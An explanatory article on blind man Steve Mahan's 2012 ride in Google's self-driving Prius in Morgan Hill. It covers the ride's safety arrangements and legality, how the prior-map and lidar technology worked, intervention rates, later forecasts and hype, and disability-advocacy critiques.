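# Steve Mahan's 2012 Ride in a Google Self-Driving Car

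## What happened on the drive in Morgan Hill?

In late January 2012 Steve Mahan, a legally blind man who ran the Santa Clara Valley Blind Center, sat in the driver's seat of a Toyota Prius while it drove itself around Morgan Hill, a small California town south of San Jose. The car took him to a Taco Bell drive-through and a dry cleaner, a trip of a mile to a mile and a half. Google had developed the car's driving system, and on 28 March 2012 it posted a three-minute film of the trip on YouTube, titled *Self-Driving Car Test: Steve Mahan*. By March 2025 the film had about 11 million views.

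A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake, with or without a person aboard to supervise. On this trip, a Google test driver sat next to Mahan in the passenger seat as the safety driver, a person trained to watch the car who can stop it or take over. Police cars were also on the road ahead of the Prius and behind it.

### Mahan and Google's car project

Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009 and announced the project a year later, according to Popular Science's *Google's Self-Driving Cars*. The work grew out of the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held for autonomous vehicles built by universities. By the time the film came out, Google's cars had driven more than 200,000 miles under computer control, navigating with lasers, radar and cameras.

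Other people from outside Google had ridden in its self-driving cars before Mahan. In MarTech's *Blind Man Is First “Driver” Of Google’s Self-Driving Car*, the journalist Danny Sullivan estimated that well over a hundred people, including himself, had ridden in one at the TED conference in 2011. Eric Bridges of the American Council of the Blind, who has no sight at all, rode in one on the Interstate that same year. Mahan's ride was unusual because he sat in the driver's seat. Google told Sullivan that it normally tested the car with two engineers in the front and that this test was "definitely an exception". The film calls Mahan "Self-Driving Car User #0000000001", and Sullivan had never seen a report of anyone else from outside Google behind the wheel, though he thought there had probably been some.

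A legally blind person may still have some usable sight. For disability benefits, US federal law counts people as blind if their central acuity is 20/200 or worse in the better eye with a correcting lens. Someone with 20/200 acuity has to stand 20 feet from a letter that a person with normal sight can read from 200. The Social Security Administration's *Meaning of blindness as defined in the law* also includes people whose field of view is no more than 20 degrees across, however sharp their sight is within it. Mahan easily met this definition. According to Green Car Reports, he had lost 95 percent of his vision. The press repeated that figure widely without indicating whether it measured acuity, field or both.

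Mahan had once held a driving licence and had last been alone in a car around 2003. Jonathan Bloom (2016), in *Blind man chosen as first person to test Google's driverless car*, reported that Mahan lived two miles from the nearest bus stop and, when his family was at work, relied on paratransit, the transport service that public agencies run for disabled people. The drive in Morgan Hill was the first time he had sat in a driver's seat since going blind.

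### The errands

Mahan sat behind the wheel, with the safety driver on his right holding a laptop, and the car followed a route that Google had programmed beforehand. In the film, Mahan says, "Look, Ma, no hands," then adds that he isn't using his feet either. Sullivan said that viewers learn only about halfway through the film that Mahan is blind.

The Prius first turned off the street into a Taco Bell drive-through, and Mahan ate his taco with both hands as the car drove on. It then took him to the dry cleaner, where he picked up his clothes, and, according to Green Car Reports, brought him home. The trip included private parking lots as well as public streets. Brad Templeton, a writer on robotic cars who had a minor part in planning the film, pointed this out in 4brad's *Google video showing a new level of robocar operations* (2012), because a car that can only handle streets cannot take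 anyone from door to door.

Mahan joked that it was some of the best driving he had ever done, but he was serious about how blindness limits him. TheBlaze's *No Hands! Google's Self-Driving Car Brings Blind Into Driver's Seat* (2012) quotes his remark in the film that being "well-past legally blind" makes you "lose your timing in life." He says everyday activities take far longer and there are places he cannot go. He says a car like this would change his life by giving him "the independence and the flexibility" to go where he wants and needs to go, when he needs to. The errands he ran on the drive would be routine for a sighted person with a car.

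### How Google and the police arranged it

Detective Sergeant Troy Hoefling of the Morgan Hill Police Department oversaw the drive. Most of what the public knows about the precautions comes from two interviews he gave in the days after the film appeared, one to Sullivan and one to *PC Magazine*. He told Sullivan that police cars travelled in front of the Prius and behind it. He told *PC Magazine* that officers were in the vicinity but did not stop traffic or otherwise interfere. So the Prius had an escort but still shared the road with ordinary drivers.

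On the means of stopping the car, Hoefling gave each interviewer a different count. Sullivan heard of two: an emergency stop button on the dashboard, and a computer, connected to the vehicle, through which the safety driver had control. The *PC Magazine* interview, as TheBlaze relayed it, has three:

- a brake pedal on the passenger side;
- an emergency stop button on the centre console, within reach of anyone in the car;
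- the laptop that the Google employee holds in the film.

Both lists include the button and the computer, so they differ only on the brake pedal, and nothing Hoefling told Sullivan rules out a pedal. The longer list is probably more accurate. It is also more exact about what the controls could do. Hoefling said all three could stop the car but none could steer it, which required the steering wheel in front of Mahan. Sullivan's word "control" therefore slightly overstates what the safety driver could do. If a child had run into the road, he could have stopped the car, but to swerve he would have had to reach across Mahan, who is blind, and grab the wheel.

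### Where the reports disagree

Newspapers and websites covered the film within a day or two, and several got basic facts wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Google’s self-driving car takes a blind man to Taco Bell* places the drive in San Jose "this week" and says Google posted the film on a Thursday. But YouTube dates the film to 28 March 2012, a Wednesday, and readers were already discussing it under Templeton's post that afternoon.

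The January date rests mainly on Fox News' *Amazing! Google's self-driving car allows the blind to drive* (2015), which places the drive in Morgan Hill in late January. Although the report is dated 2015, TheBlaze quoted it on 30 March 2012, so Fox News must have published it in the week of the film's release. The report alone would not settle the disagreement with another outlet, but the police involvement supports it. Morgan Hill's police helped to arrange the drive and supplied the escort, and it would be odd for a small town's officers to run such an operation on the streets of a much larger city. The Los Angeles reporter who wrote "this week" most likely mistook the date of the film for the date of the drive, as Green Car Reports seems to have done in captioning its pictures "March 2012".

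Green Car Reports made a more consequential error when it wrote that a police officer was "riding shotgun". If so, the only other person in the front of the car would have had no training in the system, and Google's precautions would look reckless. But Hoefling told Sullivan that the passenger was a licensed driver who ultimately had control of the car, and he told *PC Magazine* that a Google representative had the laptop. In *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016), published by Waymo, the company that Google's car project became that year, an old friend of Mahan's writes that he was the trained test driver who accompanied Mahan in 2012, with a police escort. The mistake may have come from loose wording such as Fox News's earlier statement that Google enlisted Hoefling "to accompany the drive", which could be read to mean that he was in the car.

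### Was it legal?

Mahan rode in the driver's seat on a public road without a licence. Within hours of the film's release, Timothy B. Lee asked about this in a comment under Templeton's post, saying he had the impression that the law required a licensed driver in that seat. Templeton replied that the police had supervised the exercise to make sure it was safe, but this did not answer the question about licences.

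Hoefling told *PC Magazine* that he had "justified" the trip by comparing Mahan to a 15-year-old in driver's education, who has no licence but sits next to a licensed person who could take control in an emergency. He told Sullivan that the trip was legal because a licensed driver sat in the passenger seat and ultimately had control of the car.

Mahan's ride resembled a driving lesson in that Google's safety driver had roughly the same controls as a driving instructor, who commonly has a second brake but no second steering wheel. However, a learner watches the road and steers while the instructor corrects mistakes. Mahan did neither, and nobody expected him to. He was in effect a passenger in the driver's seat, while the safety driver supervised the software. California also had no rules for this kind of ride, as states do for learners.

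Bernard Lu, a senior lawyer at California's Department of Motor Vehicles, told the *New York Times* in 2010 that dozens of provisions in the state's vehicle code presumed a human being was operating the vehicle. Google's researchers had studied the same rules and concluded that their experimental cars were legal because a human driver could override any error, and Lu agreed. That reasoning did not clearly cover Mahan's ride, however. In Google's ordinary tests, an engineer at the wheel could override the software, but in Morgan Hill the person with that role sat in the front passenger seat, without a steering wheel.

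Weeks after the drive, Bryant Walker Smith, a lawyer and engineer at Stanford, asked the underlying question in *Backseat Driving* (2012): who legally drives an automated vehicle? He found that the answer might be no one, the owner, the occupant, whoever switched the system on, a company, or some combination of these. California's code did not explicitly address automated driving. It made a person who "drives a vehicle" with wanton disregard for safety guilty of reckless driving, but did not specify who that person was when software was driving. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which the United States ratified in 1950, also complicated the question by requiring every vehicle to have a driver and drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Smith noted that it was uncertain how far American courts would apply the treaty directly.

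By that test of control, Hoefling's argument about the licensed driver in the passenger seat has some merit. According to Popular Science's later summary, Smith thought the person in the driver's seat of the company's ordinary cars counts as the driver, because the software hands control back to that person. The same reasoning suggests that the driver on Mahan's trip was the man with the laptop. Yet he could only stop the car, and lawyers could have argued either way about whether a brake without a steering wheel amounts to "actual physical control", the phrase in the code.

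Smith thought that, unless legislators or officials stepped in, California would get a definite legal answer only after a police officer stopped an automated car, someone contested the ticket, and a court issued a statewide ruling. That process could hardly begin in Morgan Hill, where the police were escorting the car. The opinion of Hoefling, a local sergeant who had helped plan the event, settled whether anyone would pull Mahan over that day, but it carried no legal weight outside the town.

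Nothing in California's code forbade self-driving cars, so Green Car Reports went too far the other way when it said they were not yet legal there. GBH's *Calif. Greenlights Self-Driving Cars, But Legal Kinks Linger* (2012) came closer to the truth with "legal limbo". State legislators took the same view, writing in a bill that Senator Alex Padilla introduced on 23 February 2012, after the drive and before the film, that California "presently does not prohibit or specifically regulate" such vehicles. Smith (2012) pointed out in *Autonomous Driving Bill Introduced in California (Plus Other State Developments)* that the first version of the bill did not say who the driver was. The final text, the California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012), addressed this, and for road tests it required a licensed driver in the driver's seat, where Mahan had been sitting.

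## How much of the driving did the car do by itself?

As far as anyone involved has reported, the Prius did all the steering, accelerating and braking on Mahan's trip. Sergeant Hoefling told PCMag that its performance was "absolutely flawless". But Google had to prepare the route in advance for the software to drive it. Google's YouTube description of the film mentions "a carefully programmed route", and a company representative told PCMag about "a carefully designed course".

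### How Google prepared a route

In 2012 Google's cars could drive themselves only where a person had already driven one of the test cars. The sensors recorded the surroundings on one or more of these drives, and Google's team used the recording to make and label a detailed map of the route, called a prior map, before the car drove it by itself. Scientific American's 2011 article *Hands-Off Training* explains that Google stored the map in a data centre and loaded the part it needed onto the car's hard drive. The map marked stoplights, school zones and other fixed features, so the software did not have to identify them while driving.

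The prior map helped the car read traffic lights. Lasers and radar cannot tell red from green, so the car needed a camera, and a street scene can contain many other red lights, such as tail lights. In *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, Fairfield and Urmson (2011) described how Google used the map to predict where each light would appear, so that the software could look for it there. The map also recorded what each light controlled. They had mapped more than four thousand lights and tested the method on thousands of drives through intersections. Chris Urmson was the technical lead of Google's project, and Nathaniel Fairfield was Mahan's safety driver.

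For years, Google mapped roads before its self-driving cars drove on them. eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles* described this practice in 2010. In March 2016, the company was still mapping each new part of a town first, down to the height of the curbs, according to Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car*. So someone at Google had almost certainly driven Mahan's route before his ride.

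### What the car did on the road

The software first had to work out where the car was, and GPS was too imprecise for this. In a talk reported by Edge (2013) in *ELC*, Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer who had worked on the project since 2009, said that GPS was accurate to 5 metres "on a good day" and to 30 metres at other times. A traffic lane is less than 4 metres wide, so software that relied on GPS alone could easily calculate that the car was on the wrong side of the road.

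The car got a much better position from its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and builds a 3D picture of the surroundings. The lidar on the Prius's roof had 64 beams and spun ten times a second. Each spin covered a full circle around the car and produced about 100,000 points, accurate to 5 centimetres. *Look, No Hands* (Naone, 2011) gives the range as roughly 70 metres. The software compared these points with the prior map to work out the car's exact position. A sensor on the left rear wheel and a set of gyroscopes helped track the car's movement.

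The same comparison helped the software tell pedestrians from objects such as poles and mailboxes, because the map included only the objects. *How Google's Self-Driving Car Works* (Gianchandani, 2011) explains this in an account of a talk by Urmson and Sebastian Thrun, who led the project. Four radars, three at the front and one at the back, were less precise than the lidar but could detect things farther away and measure their speed. A camera near the rear-view mirror read the traffic lights.

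The software used this model of the car's surroundings to plan a path. Chatham said that driving was then largely a matter of following two rules: stay near the centre of the lane unless something is blocking it, and don't go faster than the car in front. These rules weren't enough for some situations, such as four-way stops. Human drivers ignore the official order of priority there, so Google had to teach the car to edge forward until the others let it go. A second, much simpler computer turned the plan into movements of the steering, brakes and accelerator.

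A self-driving Prius from 2008 helps show how much of this was new. 510 Systems, a small company that later built much of Google's hardware, made it for a television stunt in which it delivered a pizza across San Francisco's Bay Bridge. The journalist Mark Harris reported in *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google's First Self-Driving Car* that the company mapped the route beforehand, as Google later did. But the car could not predict what pedestrians or other drivers would do, so the organisers cleared the road of traffic and surrounded the car with police. The Prius crossed the bridge without trouble but then scraped a wall on the exit ramp.

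Mahan's Prius drove in ordinary traffic. Its map provided the positions of lanes, signs and traffic lights, but the car had to respond in real time to everything that moved or changed, including the colour of the lights.

### The turn into the drive-through

The film's most impressive moment, the turn off the street into Taco Bell, depended most on preparation. Danny Sullivan wrote in MarTech that the car could make the turn because the journey "had been programmed into the car", and that it could not ordinarily do this. In a post quoted in Fox News' *Google's self-driving car lets blind drive*, Google called the trip a technical experiment "outside of our core research efforts".

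"Programmed" could mean that Google scripted each movement of the turn in advance, or that it added the drive-through and the parking lots to the prior map as if they were lanes and let the software drive along them as usual. The second is more likely, because Google's cars drove this way everywhere else and a fixed script would have been dangerous in a parking lot with other moving vehicles. In either case, a person at Google had worked out how to get from the street to the restaurant window, which a sighted driver new to that Taco Bell would have done by looking.

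On the day the film came out, Brad Templeton replied to a comment on 4brad that the police supervision did not mean the film was fake: "the car does what you see". He added that the car was a prototype, and that he was not saying it was ready to hand over to a blind person.

Templeton was in a good position to know, but he was not independent. He disclosed in the same post that he had a small part in planning the film. He had also been a consultant to Google's car team since January 2011, according to his *Google Robocars*, and he wrote in *Google's robocar explained in video* (2011) that he had to keep silent about the project's internals. His claim that the car drove itself therefore deserves some caution, though it fits what Hoefling said and what Google's cars were doing elsewhere. His admission that the car wasn't ready is easier to accept, since it did not promote the project. Chatham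 said much the same in 2013 about the technology in the film: "I wish it were done now, but it's not".

### What the 200,000 miles meant

Google released the film to celebrate 200,000 miles of "computer-led driving". The software drove those miles under constant human supervision. On a normal test, one engineer was ready to grab the wheel or brake while a second watched the computer systems on a laptop. Sometimes the person at the wheel had to take over from the software because of the car or the road, and could do so by pressing a red button, tapping the brake or turning the steering wheel slightly.

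The mileage figure did not include a count of takeovers. VentureBeat reported in October 2010 that the cars had covered 140,000 miles "with occasional human control", and a year later Gianchandani relayed a figure of 190,000 miles with "only occasional human intervention", but "occasional" could mean once a day or once a month. Templeton mentions one "remarkable" stretch of 1,000 miles in which the supervisors never wanted to take over, which suggests that the cars usually needed help sooner than that. Google later published rates, but for a different period and only for cases in which the software itself detected a fault and handed over control. *Google releases detailed intervention rates* quotes an improvement from about 785 to about 5,300 miles between such cases.

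A count of takeovers would have made the cars look somewhat worse than they were. Google told its drivers to take the wheel without hesitation if they felt any safety risk, so they sometimes stepped in when the car would have coped. The accident record overstates what the software could do alone, because human supervisors contributed to it. By 2011 the cars had driven about 150,000 miles with a single reported incident, in which a human driver hit one of them from behind. Urmson told Scientific American that without people aboard the cars would "drive pretty well" until something unexpected happened.

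### The Nevada test

A better record of the car's performance comes from Las Vegas, where Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles tested one of Google's Priuses on 1 May 2012, about three months after Mahan's ride. Urmson sat in the driver's seat, another Google engineer sat beside him, and two state examiners sat in the back. The car passed. KQED's *Nevada Approves License For Google to Test Self-Driving Cars on Public Streets* reports that officials then told the public it was as safe as a human driver or perhaps safer.

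They did not mention that Google's engineers had taken control twice in 22 kilometres. Harris reported this in 2014 in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*, using the driving log, which he had obtained under freedom of information law. Google had mapped the area beforehand, chosen the route with the department's agreement, and ruled out driving in snow, ice or dense fog. Company policy also required a person to drive over railway crossings that had no signals. The route had no roundabouts, which Google had told the state were "particularly challenging".

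The Prius did well in ordinary traffic. It merged onto a freeway, stopped for pedestrians and dealt safely with a cyclist who weaved in front of it and a person who ran across the street. One examiner thought it was perhaps too cautious as it approached some lights. But when roadworks partly blocked the road, the car switched back and forth between automatic and manual modes and then braked to a halt, and Urmson had to take over. The other examiner noted that the car also needed help with some turns, but did not record why.

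### How much can one short drive show?

The Nevada figures allow a rough estimate of how surprising it was that Mahan's trip had no takeovers. Two takeovers in 22 kilometres, or 13.7 miles, is about one every 6.8 miles. If takeovers came at random at that rate, a 1.5-mile drive like Mahan's would have 0.22 on average (1.5 divided by 6.8), and the chance of having none would be e to the power −0.22, or about 80 percent.

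This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two events. At the 95 percent confidence level, two takeovers in 13.7 miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 2 miles to one every 56 miles. The chance of driving 1.5 miles without a takeover would then be between 45 and 97 percent.

The roads also differed, since Las Vegas has heavier traffic than Morgan Hill and the Nevada test included a freeway. But Mahan's Prius had to get through a drive-through and parking lots, while the Nevada examiners did not test the car in shopping centres. Takeovers cluster at places such as roadworks, and Google could choose a route that had none, which would have made a takeover in Morgan Hill less likely.

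Even without the Nevada figures, a single 1.5-mile drive with no takeovers is weak evidence of reliability. A car that needed a takeover every half mile would complete such a drive unaided about 5 percent of the time, so the trip can reasonably rule out only cars worse than that. Google also decided whether to publish the film, and was very unlikely to have released one in which the safety driver had to hit the stop button.

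### Maps, common sense and rare events

Months before Mahan's ride, John Leonard, an engineering professor at MIT, questioned how much Google's method could achieve. Leonard had led MIT's team to fourth place in the 2007 Urban Challenge, and he admired Google's work. But he told Scientific American that building the maps in advance, with people picking out the stop signs and crosswalks, was very different from letting a robot loose in the world with little prior information. His own research was on software that maps a place as the vehicle drives through it.

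But he did not think better mapping would be enough. He worried more about rare events, such as a box falling off a vehicle ahead. The car would have a split second to decide whether to drive through the box or swerve, and swerving might be worse. He thought this choice took common-sense reasoning "that no amount of pre-mapping is going to prepare you for."

Leonard illustrated the problem with No Hands Across America, a 1995 cross-country drive that he said was 98.2 percent free of human intervention, with the hard part being the other 1.8 percent. That figure is right for steering, but it overstates how much the computer did. The minivan steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), while the two researchers aboard worked the throttle and brake throughout, according to the university's *No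 Hands Across America!*.

The example also supports Leonard's argument less than he suggested. The researchers had to take the wheel because of new road surfaces without lane markings, low sun and shadows. Google's approach was good at solving these common problems. A prior map records where the lane is even if the paint is missing, and lidar supplies its own light.

Urmson defended the maps in the same article, saying that computers have no common sense and that mapping a road in advance was a way to "bootstrap some common sense into the car." A person who sees a junction for the first time can guess which light applies to which lane, while Google's car got this information from the map. His argument is a good reply to the complaint that the maps were a kind of cheating, since human drivers also do better on roads they know.

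It does not answer Leonard's point about rare events, and Urmson did not claim that it did. He said that Google had not really addressed the problem yet, which was why every test car carried two people. If the highway department moved the lanes half a width to the left, he said, the car would probably get confused. The following year, the Prius had similar trouble with roadworks in Las Vegas, which had changed a road that Google had already mapped.

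Templeton thought that in such cases the car would not run into anything but might be unable to determine where to go, and that its occupant would have to work out what to do. Mahan could not have done that, so the safety driver, who had no steering wheel, would have had to do it on his trip.

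## What did the video lead people to expect?

Google promised very little in writing. In its YouTube description of the film, which Machine Design's *Self-driving car user #00000000001* (2012) reprinted in full, Google called the drive a "technical experiment" and "a promising look" at what the technology "may one day deliver" if it could meet rigorous technical and safety standards. In a post on Google+, its social network, Google wrote that there was "much left to design and test". Google gave no date for the technology's arrival in either text.

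The film gives a different impression, presenting the car more as a product than as an experiment. It shows a man buying lunch and collecting his dry cleaning, and it labels him user number one. The number was surely a joke, but it called Mahan a user rather than a test subject, and its long row of zeros left room for billions more users. Anyone who watched the film on a news site, without Google's description beneath it, would have missed the conditions unless the reporter mentioned them.

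### How the press and Google retold it

Several reporters included caveats. Fox News said it might be years before the technology was ready for the public, and the Los Angeles Times wrote of benefits that "could come" from it. Some headlines were bolder than the articles under them. Fox News wrote in its headline that the car "allows the blind to drive", but the car had carried one blind man behind the wheel, with a safety driver beside him and police cars around him.

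Eric Bridges of the American Council of the Blind, who had ridden in one of the cars the year before, told Fox that there were "a lot of hoops" to jump through in the years to come, and gave driving licences and "regulatory stuff" as examples. He seems to have expected the delay to come more from regulators than from engineers, since he did not mention the software, which still needed a person to take over at times. He also imagined calling for a taxi and finding that "a car showed up with no one in it", which he thought could conceivably happen.

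Google itself became less cautious about the film, which it was using to recruit staff by October 2014. Its careers page *Self-Driving Car Test* described Mahan's outing as "more than just a carefully programmed test drive" and called it "the realization of a science fiction dream", a much larger claim than calling it an experiment. The page still mentions that the car was in development but omits the condition about safety standards. Google wrote the page to impress job applicants, which may explain the tone.

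### The forecasts

In 2011, the year before Mahan's ride, Chris Urmson told Scientific American that "a decade out is a safe estimate" for when the technology might reach consumers, but added that it was "really hard to say". According to the same article, many people already believed they would soon nap on the way to work while a robot drove, and Google's team did nothing to discourage this "wishful thinking".

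Sergeant Hoefling, who had overseen the Morgan Hill drive, was more cautious. In 2012 he described such cars as "a long way away". He gave no number of years and had no part in the engineering, but he knew how many precautions the mile-and-a-half drive had required.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, made the most optimistic forecast on 25 September 2012, when California's law on self-driving cars was signed at Google's headquarters. Someone asked him when everyday people would have the cars. According to the fullest account, a news report reposted as *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself*, Brin first said that more Google employees would start testing the cars within a year, and that he hoped people could use the technology more broadly "within several years after that". He said he was reluctant to "overpromise" and joked that his engineers in the audience looked stressed,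 but then said you could "count on one hand" the years until "ordinary people" could experience the cars.

Other reporters at the event recorded different forecasts. The Mountain View Voice printed the remark about one hand, but also reported that the technology would be available to the general public "several years after" the employee tests. In the Associated Press story *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill*, Chea wrote that Brin predicted the cars would be commercially available within a decade.

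These versions are compatible if they refer to different things. A person can "experience" a self-driving car just by riding in one, even with a safety driver, as Bridges had already done. Broad use of the technology requires more, and "several years" after 2013 could mean 2016 or 2020. Commercial availability within a decade meant 2022 at the latest, close to what Urmson had said the year before, so Google's public estimate of when people could buy a car had barely changed.

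Within a few weeks, commentators had dropped these distinctions and treated an offhand remark about a ride as a schedule for bringing the cars to market. Five days after the event, Naughton (2012) wrote in his Observer column *Google’s self-guided car isn’t just about automobiles* that Brin had announced Google's intention to bring the cars to market in five years. Nextgov's *Google's biggest innovation, according to Google, is its robot cars* (2012) gave the forecast as robot cars "for everyone" within five years. It also misidentified Brin as the chief executive, a job that Larry Page held.

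The film most naturally led people to imagine a blind person travelling alone, but none of these forecasts was about that. A company could sell a self-driving car, and millions of people could experience one, even if the car still needed a licensed driver ready to take over.

### The signing of SB 1298

Governor Jerry Brown arrived at the ceremony in a self-driving Prius, with Brin beside him. Brown called the car "science fiction becoming tomorrow's reality" and said that passengers would be "a little skittish" but would get over it.

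The law he signed, SB 1298, was more modest. It let companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a licensed driver at the wheel as a backup. It also required the Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for testing and operating them by 1 January 2015. Until then the law had been unclear, and PCMag reported that a spokeswoman for the California Highway Patrol did not share the local police's view that Mahan's ride was legal. Carmakers thought the state was moving too fast. Their trade group complained to the Associated Press that the law did not protect a manufacturer if someone else converted its car to drive itself.

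At the ceremony, Brin listed people he expected the cars to serve, including the blind, the elderly, the young and those too drunk to drive. He said Google had already done testing with the blind. He was almost certainly thinking of Mahan and using the Morgan Hill drive to promote the technology.

Brin also acknowledged the car's limits. He said that the software made the person at the wheel take control in construction zones, and that the fleet had managed only about 50,000 miles without a "safety critical intervention" by a human. "But that's not good enough," he added. That admission gave listeners good reason to doubt the remark about one hand.

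Three days later, PBS NewsHour reported on the new law in *Driverless Car to Hit California Roads* (2012). Its summary describes a demonstration near San Francisco in which "the director of a local center for the blind pilots the car — and survives." The summary does not name the director, but the description fits Mahan. The report may have shown the January drive again, since Waymo's later account of his rides mentions only one in 2012. In any case, "pilots" is the wrong word, because Mahan did not control the car. PBS illustrated the law with a ride that the law's rules for road tests would not have permitted.

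### Did the film raise expectations?

The sociologist Göde Both studied a German self-driving car project from the inside. He writes in *Keeping Autonomous Driving Alive* (2020) that companies and universities use such demonstrations as visual "proof" that a technology is feasible and useful. Companies also have an incentive to claim that driverless cars are within reach, because they compete for attention and money. Google's film fits this description well. It showed the car pulling up to the restaurant window but not the work of mapping the route.

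However, nobody seems to have measured the effect. There appears to be no published survey that asked people before and after the film's release when they expected driverless cars, and no study that compared people who had watched it with people who had not. The film's 11 million YouTube views accumulated over thirteen years and don't measure what viewers came to believe. The news coverage is evidence that editors found the story interesting, and Brin's remarks and the PBS report are evidence that the drive was a convenient illustration, but none of these shows that the film changed anyone's mind.

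The film probably did not have a large effect on lawmakers, since California and Nevada had both begun to act before Google released it. Senator Padilla introduced his California bill almost five weeks before the release, and Nevada approved its own testing rules in February. The film may still have helped the California bill pass.

The fifteen reader comments under the Mountain View Voice's report of the signing also give a little evidence of what the public expected. Readers argued about insurance, lawsuits, speeding tickets and whether computers had surpassed people at chess. One thought DARPA's Urban Challenge showed how far the technology had come, and another thought it proved that the cars were not ready. Nobody mentioned Mahan or blind people, although the article said that the cars would serve the blind. The few people who chose to comment in Google's home town are not a representative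 sample, but it is a bit surprising that none of them brought up the film if it was the main thing shaping expectations.

Not everyone who heard about the cars wanted one. When Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, asked the journalist Kara Swisher in October 2012 whether she would like a car that drove her, she immediately said "no". Nextgov suggested that many people shared her reaction.

Google had encouraged high hopes well before the film. When it announced the project in 2010, it said its technology could cut the 1.2 million annual deaths on the world's roads "perhaps by as much as half" (Fortune, 2010), and that self-driving cars would transform car sharing. *What Google's Sergey Brin Is Up to These Days* (Boulton, 2011) reports that at a conference in October 2011, Brin also talked about people who could not get around, but said the cars needed a lot more development.

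More forecasts followed the film. Fortune (2015) reported that Urmson's goal was for his 12-year-old son not to need a driving licence, which meant having the technology ready in four years, while most car executives were predicting a decade or more. Erik Stayton, then a graduate student at MIT, read hundreds of news articles from 2014 and 2015 for *Driverless Dreams* (2015), his thesis on how people imagined automated cars. In the popular vision he describes, the cars would be on sale in as little as five years. He connects this vision with statements by Urmson and Elon Musk, consultants' projections, and science fiction such as *Minority Report* and *Knight Rider*.

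Many other causes contributed, so the film probably strengthened an existing expectation. It had more influence on what people thought the cars were for, because it gave journalists and Google an easy example to cite of a blind man running errands.

### Goggin's criticism

Gerard Goggin, a media scholar at the University of Sydney, objects to this use of disability. In *Disability, Connected Cars, and Communication* (2019), he argues that disability became a "leitmotif" in the promotion of self-driving cars, and that disabled people served Google as "handy, resonant examples". Helping disabled people is good for a company's reputation and supplies "good news" stories that can offset worries about the same technology, such as surveillance or fatal crashes. Goggin points out that Google had also promoted Google Glass, its computerised spectacles, as a benefit to disabled people, and then abandoned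 the product.

Goggin then asks whether Google's design work matched its publicity, and finds the company's engagement with disability "patchy". In 2015 Google awarded 20 million dollars to 29 projects on accessibility, but the money came from its charitable arm and went to outside organisations. After the car project became Waymo, its publicity shifted from disabled people to easy travel for everyone. Goggin finds no major, properly funded disability programme at Google or its parent company, Alphabet.

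Goggin is right that Google used Mahan's blindness to promote the car. The careers page and Brin's remarks at the signing, neither of which he discusses, support him. His evidence that Google had little commitment to accessibility is weaker, because he relied on published material, and engineers can work on accessibility without announcing it. Google had announced the project in 2010, but Goggin writes as if the film introduced the car to the public, and so implies that Mahan was more central to the campaign than he was. Because Goggin studied how companies presented the cars, his work cannot show how viewers responded.

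Goggin's more interesting objection is to the ideal of autonomy itself. He argues that everyone depends on other people and on support systems, and that words like "driverless" hide this. Mahan, for example, spoke of independence, but his trip in Morgan Hill relied on a safety driver, a police escort and the people who had prepared the route. Goggin also points to disabled people's long campaigns for accessible public transport. Mahan lived two miles from the nearest bus stop, and a better bus service would have given him some of the same freedom without new technology.

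### What blind people had already asked for

The National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organisation, had been pursuing a car for blind people since before Google started its project. Its president, Marc Maurer, suggested the idea in 2000, and in 2004 the Federation launched the Blind Driver Challenge, which asked university engineers to build a car that a blind person could drive. Only Virginia Tech accepted at first, in 2006. Without this history, Goggin's argument could leave the impression that blind people were merely props in someone else's advertisement.

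The Federation did not want a car that would carry a blind person around. The driver had to make the decisions, so the car had to supply the information that a sighted driver gets by looking. Dennis Hong's team at Virginia Tech built a prototype in 2009 in which a voice and a series of clicks told the driver how far to turn the wheel, and a vibrating vest signalled when to speed up or slow down. On 29 January 2011 Mark Riccobono, who is blind, drove a more advanced version at the Daytona International Speedway. He steered around obstacles thrown into his path at random and passed another vehicle. (Goggin calls him the Federation's president at the time, but he took over from Maurer in 2014.)

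Riccobono, who is blind, had driven a car in public about a year before Mahan's trip. The verbs that Fox and PBS used for Mahan accurately described Riccobono, who did the driving himself, though on a racetrack and not in ordinary traffic. If the Federation's approach succeeded, blind people might one day qualify for driving licences, while success for Google's would mean they did not need them.

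Goggin quotes a March 2011 article from the Federation's magazine, which says that it matters little whether blind people end up driving "generation twelve of the blind driver vehicle, Google 26.2", or something nobody had yet imagined. At least some blind people were therefore thinking about Google's car a year before the video came out.

The National Federation of the Blind's *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat*, written in 2026 by a blind member in Arizona, makes the fullest case for welcoming the technology. He describes how being unable to drive had limited his life. At university he settled on print journalism partly because he could not drive to stories, and employers asked in interviews how he would get around. Uber and Lyft made a great difference from 2014, but some of their drivers refused to take guide dogs. A driverless car would at least remove that problem.

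In 2016 Waymo invited him to try one of its cars, with a licensed driver in the front seat, as state law then required. He credits the Federation's work for the invitation, so in his view blind people had helped shape the technology as well as its publicity. Sitting in the back, he suspected a trick and asked the driver to prove the car was driving itself. During a turn, the driver took his hand in both of his own to show that neither was on the wheel. The ride amazed him, but he still thought there was "no way this becomes mainstream".

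## When could blind people ride without a driver, and why not sooner?

Any blind adult could book a driverless ride, a trip in a self-driving car with no safety driver aboard, starting on 8 October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area in Arizona. That was eight years and eight months after the Morgan Hill drive. Mahan had already ridden alone in Austin, Texas, in October 2015, in a Google car that had no steering wheel or pedals.

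### Alone in Austin

Google worked up to the Austin ride in steps. In 2014 it gave Mahan a ride in a closed parking lot. In September 2015 Nathaniel Fairfield, his safety driver from 2012, phoned to ask if he would like to go alone. Some weeks later, Fairfield watched from the sidewalk as Mahan rode down a street in everyday traffic. It was Mahan's first time alone in a car in 12 years. Fairfield wrote in an account for Waymo that the car dealt with situations including four-way stops, a school bus, a pedestrian with a stroller and left turns across oncoming traffic.

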